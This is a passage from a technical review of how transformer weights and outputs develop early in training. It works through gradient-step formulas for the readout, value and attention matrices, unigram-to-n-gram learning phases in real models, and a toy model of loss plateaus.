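3. At the third step, $U$ is about $2\eta B$ and $V$ is of order $\eta^2$. The gradient for $A$ is of order $\eta^3$, and $A$ changes by an amount of order $\eta^4$.

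After that, the readout grows by about $\eta B$ at each step. The value matrix grows in proportion to the current readout, so its steps add up as $1 + 2 + 3 + \dots$. The query-key matrix starts far smaller but grows even faster.

| Matrix | First moves at | Leading term after $s$ steps | Numerical factor for $s = 5$, $\eta = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout $U$ | step 1 | $s\eta \, B$ | 0.025 |
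| Value $V$ | step 2 | $\binom{s}{2}\eta^2 \, \Phi^\top B^\top$ | 0.00025 |
| Query-key $A$ | step 3 | $\left(3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4 \, Q$ | 0.00000002 |

Here $\Phi$ and $Q$ are two more tables of text statistics. The model also learns a score for each distance between two positions. These scores start to change at the same time as $A$ and have the same numerical factor.

### The statistics in each matrix

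The entries of the bigram table are

$$B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{N},$$

which are the same coefficients as in Bietti and colleagues' single step. Suppose that a text has only three words and alternates between "the" and an animal, which is "cat" three times out of four and "dog" otherwise. The word "the" makes up half the text, so its entry for "cat" is $\frac12 \times \frac34 - \frac12 \times \frac13 = 0.208$. The whole table is:

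| Current word | Frequency | "the" next | "cat" next | "dog" next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | −0.167 | 0.208 | −0.042 |
| cat | 3/8 | 0.250 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| dog | 1/8 | 0.083 | −0.042 | −0.042 |

After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of "cat" after "the" rises from 33.3% to 34.0%. The probability of "dog" falls to 33.2% because "dog" follows "the" only 25% of the time, which is less than the initial 33.3%.

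The bottom two rows show a side effect of gradient descent. "The" always follows "cat" and "dog", so their rows would be identical in a table of log-probabilities. In $B$ the row for "dog" is a third as large as the row for "cat", because "dog" occurs a third as often and so contributes a third as many examples to the average gradient. The early weights therefore depend on both how strongly a word predicts its successor and how often the word occurs.

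Multiplying the table by its transpose, as $B^\top B$, compares words by what comes before them. Im and colleagues call this the interchangeability mapping. In the example, the entry for "cat" and "dog" is positive (0.009) because both follow "the". The entries for either animal with "the" are negative (−0.069 and −0.028). In a real corpus of children's stories, the words this mapping links most strongly to "happy" include "sad", "excited" and "scared".

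The context table $\Phi$ covers longer distances. Its entry for tokens $i$ and $j$ measures how much of the text before $i$ consists of $j$, averaged over positions and centred. In the same stories, "fish" has high entries for "pond", "lake" and "boat". Im and colleagues chose the words in these lists from the top 30 in each case, so the lists show that the tables contain sensible associations, but not how common they are.

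The value matrix, $\Phi^\top B^\top$, combines the context and bigram tables. Suppose a head attends to the earlier word "pond". The table $\Phi$ links "pond" to words that tend to come later, such as "fish", and the table $B$ links "fish" to the words that usually come directly before it. The head adds those preceding words to the residual stream, because the readout has already learned to predict "fish" after them. The effect on the logits is $\Phi^\top B^\top B$, so "pond" raises the logits of both "fish" and words interchangeable with it.

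The attention table $Q$ is built from the same effect. For each position in the training text, the calculation scores every token so far by how much attending to it would raise the logit of the correct next token. It subtracts the average score from each score, divides by the number of tokens so far (because attention starts out uniform) and assigns the result to the pair of current token and scored token. Averaging these results over the text gives a table that makes each token attend more to the tokens that help predict the token that follows it.

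### Why attention comes last

Other derivations with different starting points give an order similar to Im and colleagues', which suggests that the order isn't just an artefact of starting every matrix at zero. Bietti and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer model on artificial text made from 65 characters. Most characters followed a fixed bigram table. A few trigger characters were each followed by an output character that changed between sequences, so the model had to find it earlier in the same sequence. The researchers froze the embeddings, readout and value matrices at random values, and fixed the query matrices.

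"Birth of a Transformer" proves that three gradient steps can build the mechanism for in-context lookup when they train the second layer's output matrix first, then its key matrix, then the first layer's key matrix. The theorem assumes this order, so the proof alone is weak evidence that ordinary training would follow it. The paper's experiments are better evidence. When the output matrix was frozen for the first 300 iterations, the model learned nothing from training the key matrices in that time. The output matrix, however, learned the right associations while attention was still roughly uniform. When all the trainable matrices were trained together, the model learned the fixed bigrams first and took longer to learn the in-context lookup.

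The newest result, *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026), trains a single head on a much simpler task, deciding whether a string of any length contains one particular symbol. The model has an attention weight and an output weight for each of $d$ symbols, and its answer is the attention-weighted average of the output weights, minus 1. It solves the task if the target symbol has an output weight of 2, all the others have 0, and the head puts nearly all its attention on the target wherever it occurs. The answer is then about 1 for strings with the symbol and −1 for strings without it.

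When they trained both sets of weights together, the output weight of the target symbol grew larger than the others before attention changed. They then proved that after one attention step from uniform attention, no later training of the output weights can solve the task for every possible target symbol. An output step, then an attention step, then further output training does solve it. Much as in Im and colleagues' calculation, the attention-first schedule fails because the attention gradient favours symbols whose current output weights happen to reduce the error, and those weights are arbitrary before training.

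This proof doesn't require the output weights to start at zero, so the order seems less likely to be a product of zero initialisation. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's experiments on other small tasks, the output-first schedule also beat the other separated schedules in most cases. But these models have only one or two layers and were trained by gradient descent on artificial tasks.

### How long the formulas hold

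Im and colleagues prove their formulas for a limited number of steps. For a model with $L$ layers and texts of $T$ tokens, the limit is

$$s \le \frac{1}{\eta} \min\left(\frac{1}{12L}, \frac{5}{8\sqrt{T}}\right), \qquad \text{provided that } L \le \frac{\sqrt{T}}{4} .$$

The theorem also requires texts of at least 60 tokens and a vocabulary of at least 500. The paper's test model has 3 layers and is trained on 200-token texts with a learning rate of 0.005. The theorem covers five steps for this model, and adding a fourth layer would violate the condition on depth.

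The predictions barely change in five steps. No entry of $B$ can exceed 1, so with a factor of 0.025 the largest possible logit is about 0.025, and no token's probability can move more than about 2.5% from an even guess. For ordinary word frequencies the change is far smaller. Im and colleagues acknowledge that the learned features barely affect the model's output text at this stage.

The theorem also bounds how far the real weights can be from the formulas. For the readout, the error is at most $3s^2\eta^2$, while the predicted matrix has norm $s\eta\|B\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the Frobenius norm. The bound is informative only when it is smaller than this norm, which requires $3s\eta < \|B\|$.

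$\|B\|$ is larger when the text is more predictable. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) approximates web text with Zipf's law, in which the $k$th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$, and applies the same rule to the words that follow any given word. With a vocabulary of 3,000 words, this gives a norm of about 0.022, and the bound is informative for only the first step. If every word had one possible successor, the norm would be about 0.15 and the bound would be informative for all five steps. Children's stories probably fall in between. For a one-layer model, Im and colleagues prove a much tighter bound for the second step. Under the same Zipf approximation, it limits the error to about 0.2% of the size of the predicted matrix.

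The attention bound is much weaker. The theorem allows an error of $13s^5\eta^5T$ in the query-key matrix. The norms in Im and colleagues' proof imply that $\|Q\|$ is at most about 5 for 200-token texts. In the test model, the allowed error is then over 200 times the size of the predicted matrix at each of steps three to five, so even a query-key matrix that had stayed at zero would satisfy the bound. The bound becomes informative with a zero start and a far smaller learning rate, so the formula is a leading term. But at the learning rate Im and colleagues used, the evidence for the formula has to come from experiments.

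They also prove a version for random initial weights, but those weights must be much smaller than is common in practice. For the test model, their standard deviation has to be about $2 \times 10^{-13}$ or less. Bietti and colleagues describe a variance of one over the width as common, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.02 for a width of 2,048. With initial weights of this larger size, every matrix has a nonzero gradient at the first step, and the value matrix's first update depends on a random readout.

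Real models are also too deep for the theorem to apply at the sequence lengths they train on. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers and trains on sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the theorem allows at most 11 layers. A 24-layer model would need sequences of at least 9,216 tokens. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect the formulas to be right for Pythia, though they could still be.

### The test on children's stories

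Im and colleagues tested the formulas on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. They kept the 3,000 most common words and trained their three-layer model on 65,536 texts in batches of 2,048, so one pass through the data (an epoch) took 32 steps and 100 epochs took 3,200. They calculated the predicted matrices from the first batch and compared them with the learned ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional.

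| Matrix | Lowest similarity, 3,000 words | Lowest similarity, 10,000 word pieces | Loss after removing the predicted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | 5.350 to 5.361 |
| Value | 0.9992 | 0.9988 | 6.192 to 6.526 |
| Readout | 0.9985 | 0.9979 | 8.287 |

The similarities come from runs with a small learning rate (0.005), and the run with word pieces lasted only 10 epochs. The agreement is very close and lasted for 3,200 steps, about 600 times longer than the theorem guarantees, so the proof is very conservative.

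But the small learning rate also makes this an easy test. The predicted gradient changes only as the model's predictions move away from equal probabilities for every word, and after 3,200 steps they hadn't moved far. The readout's factor $s\eta$ is 16 by then, which gives a logit of about 0.16 for a word that makes up 5% of the text and a successor that follows it 20% of the time.

The run with a learning rate of 0.05 is a harder test, because the theorem doesn't cover even one step at that rate. Each matrix had a similarity to its predicted form of at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100, by which point the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. A similarity of 0.7 means that the predicted direction accounts for about half of the learned matrix's squared length. The model was still poor after 100 epochs, since knowing only the word frequencies would give a loss of about 5.9 on text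 that followed Zipf's law exactly.

The last column of the table comes from this second run, whose final loss was 5.349. Im and colleagues removed the part of each matrix that lay along its predicted direction and measured the loss again. Doing this to the readout raised the loss above 8.01, the loss from a uniform guess, while doing it to a query-key matrix raised the loss by at most 0.012. This fits the predicted order, in which attention changes least. It also means that the attention formula describes weights that hardly affected the predictions at any point in the test.

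Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of a matrix. The comparison therefore supports the predicted directions but doesn't directly check factors such as $s\eta$ and $\binom{s}{2}\eta^2$.

### Rare words and Adam

All of this assumes plain gradient descent, which Kunstner and Bach show is slow when word frequencies are as uneven as in real text. In their bigram model, which has a single matrix and a squared-error loss, the remaining error in a word's row shrinks at every step by a fraction proportional to the word's frequency, so a word that is a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as long to learn.

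Under Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs to cut the excess loss to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its starting value grows as $N^{1-\varepsilon}$, where $N$ is the vocabulary size. For small $\varepsilon$, this is almost proportional to $N$. Kunstner and Bach compare this with sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam that moves every weight by the same amount and needs a number of steps that grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. They estimate that sign descent is about 100 times faster for ordinary vocabularies, and the predicted curves were close to the measured ones for 32,000 tokens of real web text. In *Learning and Transferring Sparse Contextual Bigrams with Linear Transformers*, Ren, Wang and Lee (2024) avoid the same slowdown in a model with one layer of linear attention by dividing each token's gradient by its frequency.

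Adam should therefore change Im and colleagues' formulas considerably. Its first step is almost the same size for every weight, so the readout's first update keeps roughly the signs of $B$ but not the differences in size. In the three-word example, the cosine similarity between $B$ and its signs is still 0.86. For 3,000 words whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, it is at most about 0.03, because a few common pairs account for most of $B$'s magnitude while all nine million signs have equal weight. Early in training, each entry still moves in the direction that the bigram statistics predict, but the matrix as a whole barely resembles the one the formula gives.

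The differences between $\eta$, $\eta^2$ and $\eta^4$ disappear too. If every matrix starts at zero, the value matrix still starts moving only at the second step and the query-key matrix at the third, but both then move about as fast as the readout. If the initial weights have the usual size, all the matrices move at the first step. He and colleagues found that the readout lagged in Pythia-1B at step 1,000, as one might expect once it has lost its head start. Their finding concerns grammar at a later stage, so it doesn't contradict the derivation, but it shows that "readout first" doesn't reliably hold throughout early training.

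### The comparison with Pythia-1.4B

Im and colleagues also looked for their statistics in Pythia-1.4B, a real language model trained with Adam. It has feed-forward blocks, several heads per layer and embedding vectors much shorter than its vocabulary, so they couldn't compare its matrices with the formulas directly. Instead they fed in each token on its own and recorded the vectors before and after every layer. For attention, they averaged the query-key products of a layer's heads and used the recorded vectors to convert the result into a score for every pair of tokens.

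They then computed covariance matrices, which describe how similar any two tokens are, and compared them with those of $\Phi^\top B^\top$ and $Q$. They calculated the predicted tables from 100,000 web texts. At early checkpoints the agreement was very strong for the vectors in all layers, and for attention in all layers except the first. It weakened as training went on, starting with the earlier layers. A second collection of web text gave very similar results for the vectors.

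This is good evidence that tokens the theory groups together are also similar inside a Pythia model early in training. It is weaker evidence for the formulas, because a covariance matrix discards a lot of information. For attention, the matrix shows which tokens have similar attention patterns but not what those patterns are. Shuffling the attended tokens in the same way for every attending token would leave the matrix unchanged, even though "fish" might then attend to "Tuesday" instead of "pond".

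Im and colleagues also rescaled each row of the predicted tables to the same length to allow for differences in architecture. This removes much of the weighting by word frequency, which is the part of the prediction most likely to fail under Adam. That may be part of why the comparison works so well on a model trained with Adam.

The paper doesn't describe a baseline, such as the same measurement on an untrained model or with statistics from shuffled text. A baseline would help because the cosine similarity between two covariance matrices can't be negative, so chance agreement is above zero. If the vectors in both sets share a common direction that isn't subtracted, the similarity can be high for that reason alone. Li and colleagues found that the vectors in untrained transformers can share such a direction. The results for individual heads partly substitute for a baseline. In layer 2, high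 similarity appeared only at later checkpoints, so the measure isn't automatically high for every set of weights.

Even a good baseline would not rule out that a model could arrive at the same similarities without passing through these particular gradient steps. Many methods of learning from text group words that appear near similar words. Elhage and colleagues point out that early word embeddings, which came from much simpler models than transformers, also amounted to factorisations of a table of word-pair statistics.

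A more direct test seems possible. The direct path $W_U W_E$ has one entry for every pair of tokens, like $B$, so researchers could compare the two without covariance matrices. They could subtract the values of $W_U W_E$ at step 0 from its values at Pythia's checkpoints for steps 1, 2, 4 and 8, then compare the differences with a version of the formula for Adam. Im and colleagues' comparison with Pythia leaves out the readout, although their theorem is strongest for the readout formula.

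Real models may also store much of their bigram knowledge in feed-forward blocks, which an attention-only theory leaves out. When Im and colleagues excluded the feed-forward output from the recorded vectors, the result changed noticeably only in the first layer. They suggest that early feed-forward blocks may do the same job as the predicted value matrix. *Bigram Subnetworks*, a study of trained language models, found that less than 0.2% of a model's parameters are enough for basic bigram predictions, and that most of these parameters are in the first feed-forward block.

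*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* reports an experiment on Pythia-1B. Given the prompt "Madrid is located in", the full model assigned a probability of 0.499 to "the", a common word after "in", and 0.079 to "Spain". After the researchers replaced feed-forward weights with a low-rank approximation, "the" fell to 0.027 and "Spain" rose to 0.300. Im and colleagues' model has no feed-forward block, so it would have to store the pair "in the" in the readout. The theory could therefore be right that a real model learns word pairs first but wrong about which matrix learns them.

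## From word frequencies to longer sequences: the order seen in real models

Comparing a real model's outputs with simple statistics is much easier than comparing its weights with a formula. Researchers count the n-grams in a training corpus, build a predictor from the counts, and measure how closely a language model's outputs match the predictor's at each checkpoint. An n-gram predictor uses the previous n − 1 tokens, so a unigram predictor ignores the context and gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the corpus.

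Studies of this kind have repeatedly found that a model's outputs first resemble a unigram predictor, then a bigram predictor, then predictors that use longer sequences. The formulas of Im and colleagues start with word pairs, so they seem to leave out the unigram phase.

### Word frequencies, then word pairs

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) compared how language models and children learn words. They trained four models of 37 to 109 million parameters. Two were transformers: a GPT-2-style model, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The other two were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. One read in a single direction and the other in both.

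They tracked each model's surprisal (its cross-entropy loss in bits) for 611 words that young children learn. An LSTM's surprisal for "lollipop" rose before it fell. The word is so rare that a model predicting from word frequencies gives it a lower probability than a uniform guess would, so the rise suggested that the LSTM had gone through a phase of predicting this way.

To test this, Chang and Bergen measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a reference distribution $q$ and the model's distribution $p$:

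$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \log_2 \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

This is zero when the two distributions are identical. All four models came closest to the unigram distribution first and the bigram distribution later, and moved away from each afterwards. These moves away are important evidence, because any good model's predictions resemble word frequencies to some extent.

A model's divergence from the bigram distribution can fall even if the model has learned only word frequencies. For the models that read in one direction, a pure unigram predictor would have had an average divergence of 3.86 bits from the bigram predictor. The models' divergence fell to roughly this level just from learning word frequencies, so only the further fall was evidence that they had learned word pairs.

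Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model five times, with 222 checkpoints per run, and recorded its surprisal for a million tokens of unseen text. Its correlation with unigram surprisal peaked around step 1,000, followed by its correlations with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram surprisal, in that order.

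The text the models generated changed in a similar way. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens were "the", a comma or a period. By step 1,000, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which exaggerates the dominance of common tokens because a token half as probable as another appears only about a tenth as often. Still, the phases overlap, since the models were already producing common phrases when their correlation with word frequencies peaked.

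### Tests on artificial text

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, used a different test on the Pythia models. They generated text from unigram and bigram predictors and measured each model's loss on it. The unigram text has realistic word frequencies but no meaningful order. In the bigram text, each token also plausibly follows the one before. A model that relies only on word frequencies should do well on the unigram text, while a model that also uses the preceding words to make its predictions should do worse.

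In models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the loss on unigram text reached its minimum before the loss on bigram text did, with both minimums between steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose until about step 1,024, as the models came to depend on statistics that the artificial text lacked. The curves were nearly the same across random seeds.

After that, the losses fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, because the 12-billion-parameter model's loss now decreased over the course of each sequence. The earlier tokens are evidence that the text is artificial, and a model that can use this evidence can return to simpler predictions. A low loss late in training therefore doesn't mean the model has gone back to its early state.

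### The broadest comparison

Michaelov and colleagues ran the most extensive test of the order, on all 1,418 of their checkpoints. They took words from natural English sentences that were absent from the models' training data. For each word, they compared the model's log-probability with those from 1- to 5-gram predictors. If a long sequence didn't occur in the corpus, the predictor fell back on a shorter one.

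In all the model families, correlations with shorter n-grams peaked before correlations with longer ones. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell furthest in the larger models. This strongly supports the order from word frequencies to longer sequences for open models with public checkpoints.

The falling correlations also help with a problem of interpretation. The log-probability in a bigram table is the sum of two terms:

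$$\ln P(j \mid i) = \ln P(j) + \ln \frac{P(j \mid i)}{P(j)}$$

The first term is word frequency, so a model can correlate with the bigram table without having learned any word pairs. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) shows that this effect can be large. It reports on probes used to recover such statistics from the internal vectors of two models. The probes recovered unigram log-probability best in both models. They recovered the second term much less well than the full bigram log-probability. But word frequency alone can't explain why a model's correlation with bigrams would keep rising while its correlation with unigrams falls.

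Michaelov and colleagues then used linear regression to test how well three simple quantities together could predict the models' log-probabilities. These were a word's unigram log-probability, its 5-gram log-probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. They measured similarity by comparing the word's vector with the average vector of its context, taking the word vectors from a separate, simpler model.

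The regression coefficients went through three phases. First, the unigram coefficient rose sharply while the 5-gram coefficient dipped slightly below zero. Then the unigram coefficient fell and the 5-gram coefficient rose. Finally, the changes slowed.

At the peak of the unigram phase, the regression on three heuristics explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. This mostly means that models at this point predict word frequencies, not that the three heuristics account for nearly everything a language model does. The fit then fell, though it stayed at or above 50% even for the largest models. The regression also covers only the probability of the word that actually came next, not the whole distribution over possible words.

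The timing was much less consistent than the order. Larger Pythia models generally reached the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two Open-GPT2 models reached them later. The number of training tokens doesn't explain the differences either, since models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, generally reached the phases in fewer steps than Pythia while seeing about a quarter as many tokens per step.

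A theory based on gradient steps might work better with the sum of the learning rates used so far as its measure of training time. During a linear warmup, this sum grows with the square of the step number, so a warmup four times as long should double the step at which a phase arrives, as long as the phase still falls within the warmup. Belrose and colleagues trained two small Pythia models with a longer warmup and found no consistent effect on the shape of the curves, but a better test of this prediction would be to measure how far the low points moved.

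### Signs of the phases in the weights

The unigram phase leaves a simple trace in the readout matrix. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) used least squares to fit one vector $d$ whose dot product with each token's readout row approximates the logarithm of that token's frequency, up to a constant. The fit used only the readout matrix and token counts. They scored it by dividing its KL divergence by that of a uniform guess, so 0 means a perfect fit and 1 means no improvement on uniform.

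In Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the score started near 1 and fell by a factor of ten within a few hundred steps. Finished models of up to 405 billion parameters had the same kind of direction. Liu and colleagues also measured how strongly a model's final vector pointed along this direction. The measurement fell as coherent context accumulated but stayed high when they shuffled the tokens, so finished models still rely on word frequencies when the context is uninformative.

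Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found a clear bigram stage in a model much closer to those that theorists analyse. It had two attention layers, no feed-forward blocks and about 3 million parameters, and they trained it on real text. They divided its training into stages without using n-grams at all. Instead they estimated the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which describes how many ways the weights can change without raising the loss much. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, then

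$$V(\epsilon) \approx C\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

for small $\epsilon$, where $C$ and $m$ are constants for that minimum. A lower $\lambda$ means more freedom to change the weights. The researchers placed a boundary wherever the estimated $\lambda$ levelled off during training.

| Steps | Main change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Its predictions approach bigram statistics |
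| 900 to 6,500 | It starts using token positions and learns common 3- and 4-grams |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads develop |

Near the first boundary, the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the bigram distribution was only 0.3 nats above the bigram distribution's own entropy. This gap is the average KL divergence, so the model was about 0.43 bits from a bigram predictor. Chang and Bergen's figure of 3.86 bits for a unigram predictor gives a rough sense of scale, although it comes from a different corpus and vocabulary.

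Hoogland and colleagues don't include a separate unigram phase among their stages. They found similar stages with other random seeds, but they present the model as a case study and do not claim that every transformer develops this way.

A model can also retain bigram knowledge after its outputs no longer follow bigram statistics. *Bigram Subnetworks*, a later study by Chang and Bergen, used continuous sparsification to find the weights responsible for this knowledge. The method freezes the model's weights and trains a mask that keeps some of them and sets the rest to zero. The training objective rewards the masked model for matching the bigram distribution and penalises it for keeping many weights. The embeddings and readout stay intact, so the mask measures what the rest of the network has to add to them.

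A subnetwork of about 10 million weights was enough to reproduce bigram predictions closely, whatever the size of the model. In the finished Pythia-1B, the best subnetwork's surprisals correlated with bigram surprisals at 0.987, compared with 0.632 for the full model. The subnetworks reproduced bigram predictions most accurately at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did. The model therefore seems to have kept learning word pairs while other parts of the network increasingly changed its predictions.

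A flexible enough search could find a bigram predictor in almost any large network, so finding one doesn't show that the trained model uses it. Chang and Bergen did find such subnetworks in randomly initialised models, particularly when they inserted trained embeddings and readouts, but the correlations were lower. Their removal experiment is better evidence that the trained model uses these weights. Removing the bigram subnetwork severely damaged a model's predictions and left it repeating one frequent token, whereas removing a random subnetwork of the same size and layout had almost no effect.

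### Does the order come from the text?

If transformers alone went through these phases, attention might be the cause. Michaelov and colleagues therefore trained Mamba and RWKV models alongside a Pythia-style transformer. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward, and RWKV is a modern recurrent network. Models with the same seed saw the same text at the same steps.

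All three architectures went through the same phases. From step 80 onwards, their log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher across architectures and seeds. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next token may be the main, perhaps decisive, cause of the phases. They note that their Mamba and RWKV models were small and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

Chang and Bergen had made a similar argument from LSTMs and transformers. They wrote that neither GPT-2 nor BERT has an architectural reason to favour adjacent tokens. This isn't quite right for GPT-2, because its direct path makes bigram predictions easy. The argument is stronger for BERT. The token it predicts is hidden, so information about the neighbouring tokens can reach that position only through attention, yet BERT also had a bigram phase (using the neighbours on both sides).

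These comparisons show that the order doesn't require standard attention or a direct path from the current token. They don't show that the text alone produces it, because all the models also learn by gradient descent and use a readout to turn an internal vector into logits. A lack of examples can't fully explain why Pythia takes many steps to reach its bigram phase. A word that makes up 1% of the text occurs about 21,000 times in a single Pythia batch, so a bigram table counted from that batch would already be useful for common words. The delay must therefore come partly from how neural networks learn.

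Belrose and colleagues offer a general explanation for the order. They represent a text as one long vector $x$ of zeros and ones and expand the model's average loss around the average text $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = \sum_\alpha \frac{\partial^\alpha L(\mu)}{\alpha!}\, \mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^\alpha\right]$$

Each $\alpha$ picks out a combination of entries in $x$, and the last factor is a moment of the data, such as a variance or covariance. Belrose and colleagues prove that for text the moments correspond to n-gram statistics. At initialisation, higher-order terms should contribute much less to the loss if the loss's higher derivatives aren't unusually large. Training then makes the derivatives correlate with the moments, and they suppose the second-order term becomes important first, then the third, and so on.

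They present this step as intuition and do not prove it. The expansion doesn't depend on attention, so it fits the results from other architectures, and they found a similar progression in image classifiers. But a second-order moment can involve any two positions, and their formal definition of an n-gram includes sequences with gaps. The argument therefore gives a reason for models to learn pairs before triples, but not adjacent pairs before distant ones.

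Experiments that change the training data can test the role of text more directly. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) showed in controlled experiments that, when models learn to compare entities, the entities' Zipfian distribution drives an early phase where models rely on frequency. A similar experiment for n-grams could test whether the bigram phase begins sooner when word frequencies are more equal but neighbouring words remain strongly linked.

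### Why the formulas skip the unigram phase

In Im and colleagues' calculation, the first gradient step makes the readout proportional to the bigram table $B$. This table can be split into two parts:

$$B_{ij} = P(i)\left(P(j) - \frac{1}{N}\right) + P(i)\left(P(j \mid i) - P(j)\right)$$

The first part favours common tokens whatever the current token is, and the second contains the word-pair information. Both appear at the first step and grow at the same rate, so the formula predicts no separate unigram phase. In the earlier three-word example, "the" makes up half the text but never follows itself. A unigram phase would raise the probability of "the" after "the", but the formula lowers it from the first step.

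The one-hot vectors are probably responsible. Every token in Im and colleagues' model has an input vector perpendicular to all the others, so at the first step the readout learns about each current token separately. Suppose instead that the final vector for current token $i$ is $h_i = c + d_i$, where $c$ is the same for every token. Let the vectors $d_i$ be perpendicular to $c$ and to each other, and let them all have the same length $|d|$. One gradient step on a readout that starts at zero then gives token $j$ the logit

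$$\eta\left[\,|c|^2\left(P(j) - \frac{1}{N}\right) + |d|^2\,P(i)\left(P(j \mid i) - \frac{1}{N}\right)\right].$$

The first term is a unigram term, and the second is the original bigram formula. The unigram term is usually much larger because every position in the text contributes to it, whereas only the occurrences of token $i$ contribute to the bigram term. For example, if the current word makes up 0.1% of the text and one particular word follows it half the time, the bigram term for that pair is about $0.0005|d|^2$. The unigram term for a word that makes up 5% of the text is about $0.05|c|^2$, which is 100 times larger if $c$ and $d_i$ have equal lengths.

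The unigram term also stops growing once the model's average prediction for every token matches that token's frequency. At that point, the readout's gradient has no component along $c$, and only differences between contexts are left to learn. So this slightly less simplified model produces a unigram phase followed by a bigram phase without needing attention.

The explanation fits Liu and colleagues' frequency direction in the readout and the shared direction that Li and colleagues found in the vectors of some untrained transformers. But the calculation assumes plain gradient descent. With Adam, the first step would push all the common tokens up by similar amounts and all the rare ones down, so the model would need more steps to get the frequencies right. A good test would be to check whether the unigram phase begins later in Llama-style models, in which Li and colleagues found much weaker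 initial preferences.

### What the derivations add

Michaelov and colleagues' results establish an order in the outputs, but not where a model stores the statistics or why it learns from adjacent words before distant ones. In Im and colleagues' derivation, the readout learns from the current token before the value matrix learns from earlier ones, which would explain both. BERT's bigram phase suggests that this can't be the only reason for the order, and adjacent words may just be the most informative.

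The derivation also predicts that associations between a word and its wider context begin to form very early, through the value matrix. In Michaelov and colleagues' regression, the coefficient for similarity in meaning rose during the first phase, before the 5-gram coefficient did, even after they controlled for word frequency. This matches the prediction only loosely, because similarity between word vectors is not the same statistic as the context table in the formula.

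Real models give less support to the prediction that, under plain gradient descent, the readout learns a rare word's successors more slowly than a common word's. Chang and colleagues measured how early their models learned to predict each of the million tokens. The frequency of the predicted token explained 76% of the variation, while the frequency of the preceding tokens explained less than 3%, even when they counted only the token immediately before. Training with Adam instead of plain gradient descent may account for much of this mismatch. The measure also counts a token as learned once the model is halfway from a uniform guess to its best prediction, and many common tokens may pass that point during the unigram phase.

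The formulas explain little about how models learn sequences longer than two tokens, because the context table doesn't record how far apart two words were and attention is still almost uniform at this stage. To learn a trigram, a model has to pick out the token at a particular earlier position, which Hoogland and colleagues' model began to do only after its bigram stage. Some theories of loss plateaus are about that later transition.

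## Loss plateaus and sudden drops

Small transformers trained on artificial tasks often stop improving for a long time and then learn most of the task at once. Theorists usually trace such a plateau to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but moving in some direction would still lower the loss. Training slows down near the saddle point and speeds up as the model moves away from it.

### A plateau with two weights

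The simplest model with this behaviour has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $abx$ for an input $x$. Suppose the correct output is $x$ itself, so training has to bring the product $ab$ to 1. If the loss is half the squared error and the inputs have a mean square of 1, then

$$L = \tfrac12 (1 - ab)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = a\,(1-ab).$$

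Each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor, as with a head's value and output matrices. If both weights are 0.01, both gradients are about 0.01, even though the output is almost entirely wrong. If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero. That point is a saddle, because increasing both weights together lowers the loss, while increasing one and decreasing the other raises it.

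Let both weights start at a small positive value $\alpha$, and let $t$ be the learning rate times the number of steps. For small steps, the product $p = ab$ follows $dp/dt = 2p(1-p)$, which gives

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (1/\alpha^2 - 1)\,e^{-2t}} .$$

The product grows exponentially at first and reaches one half at about $t = \ln(1/\alpha)$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the approximate step counts are:

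| Starting weights | Steps until the product reaches 0.1 | Steps from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 120 | 220 |
| 0.01 | 350 | 220 |
| 0.001 | 580 | 220 |
| 0.0001 | 810 | 220 |

Making the starting weights ten times smaller adds about 230 steps to the plateau but doesn't change how long the drop takes. A single merged weight $w$ has no plateau, because its gradient, $1 - w$, is largest at the start.

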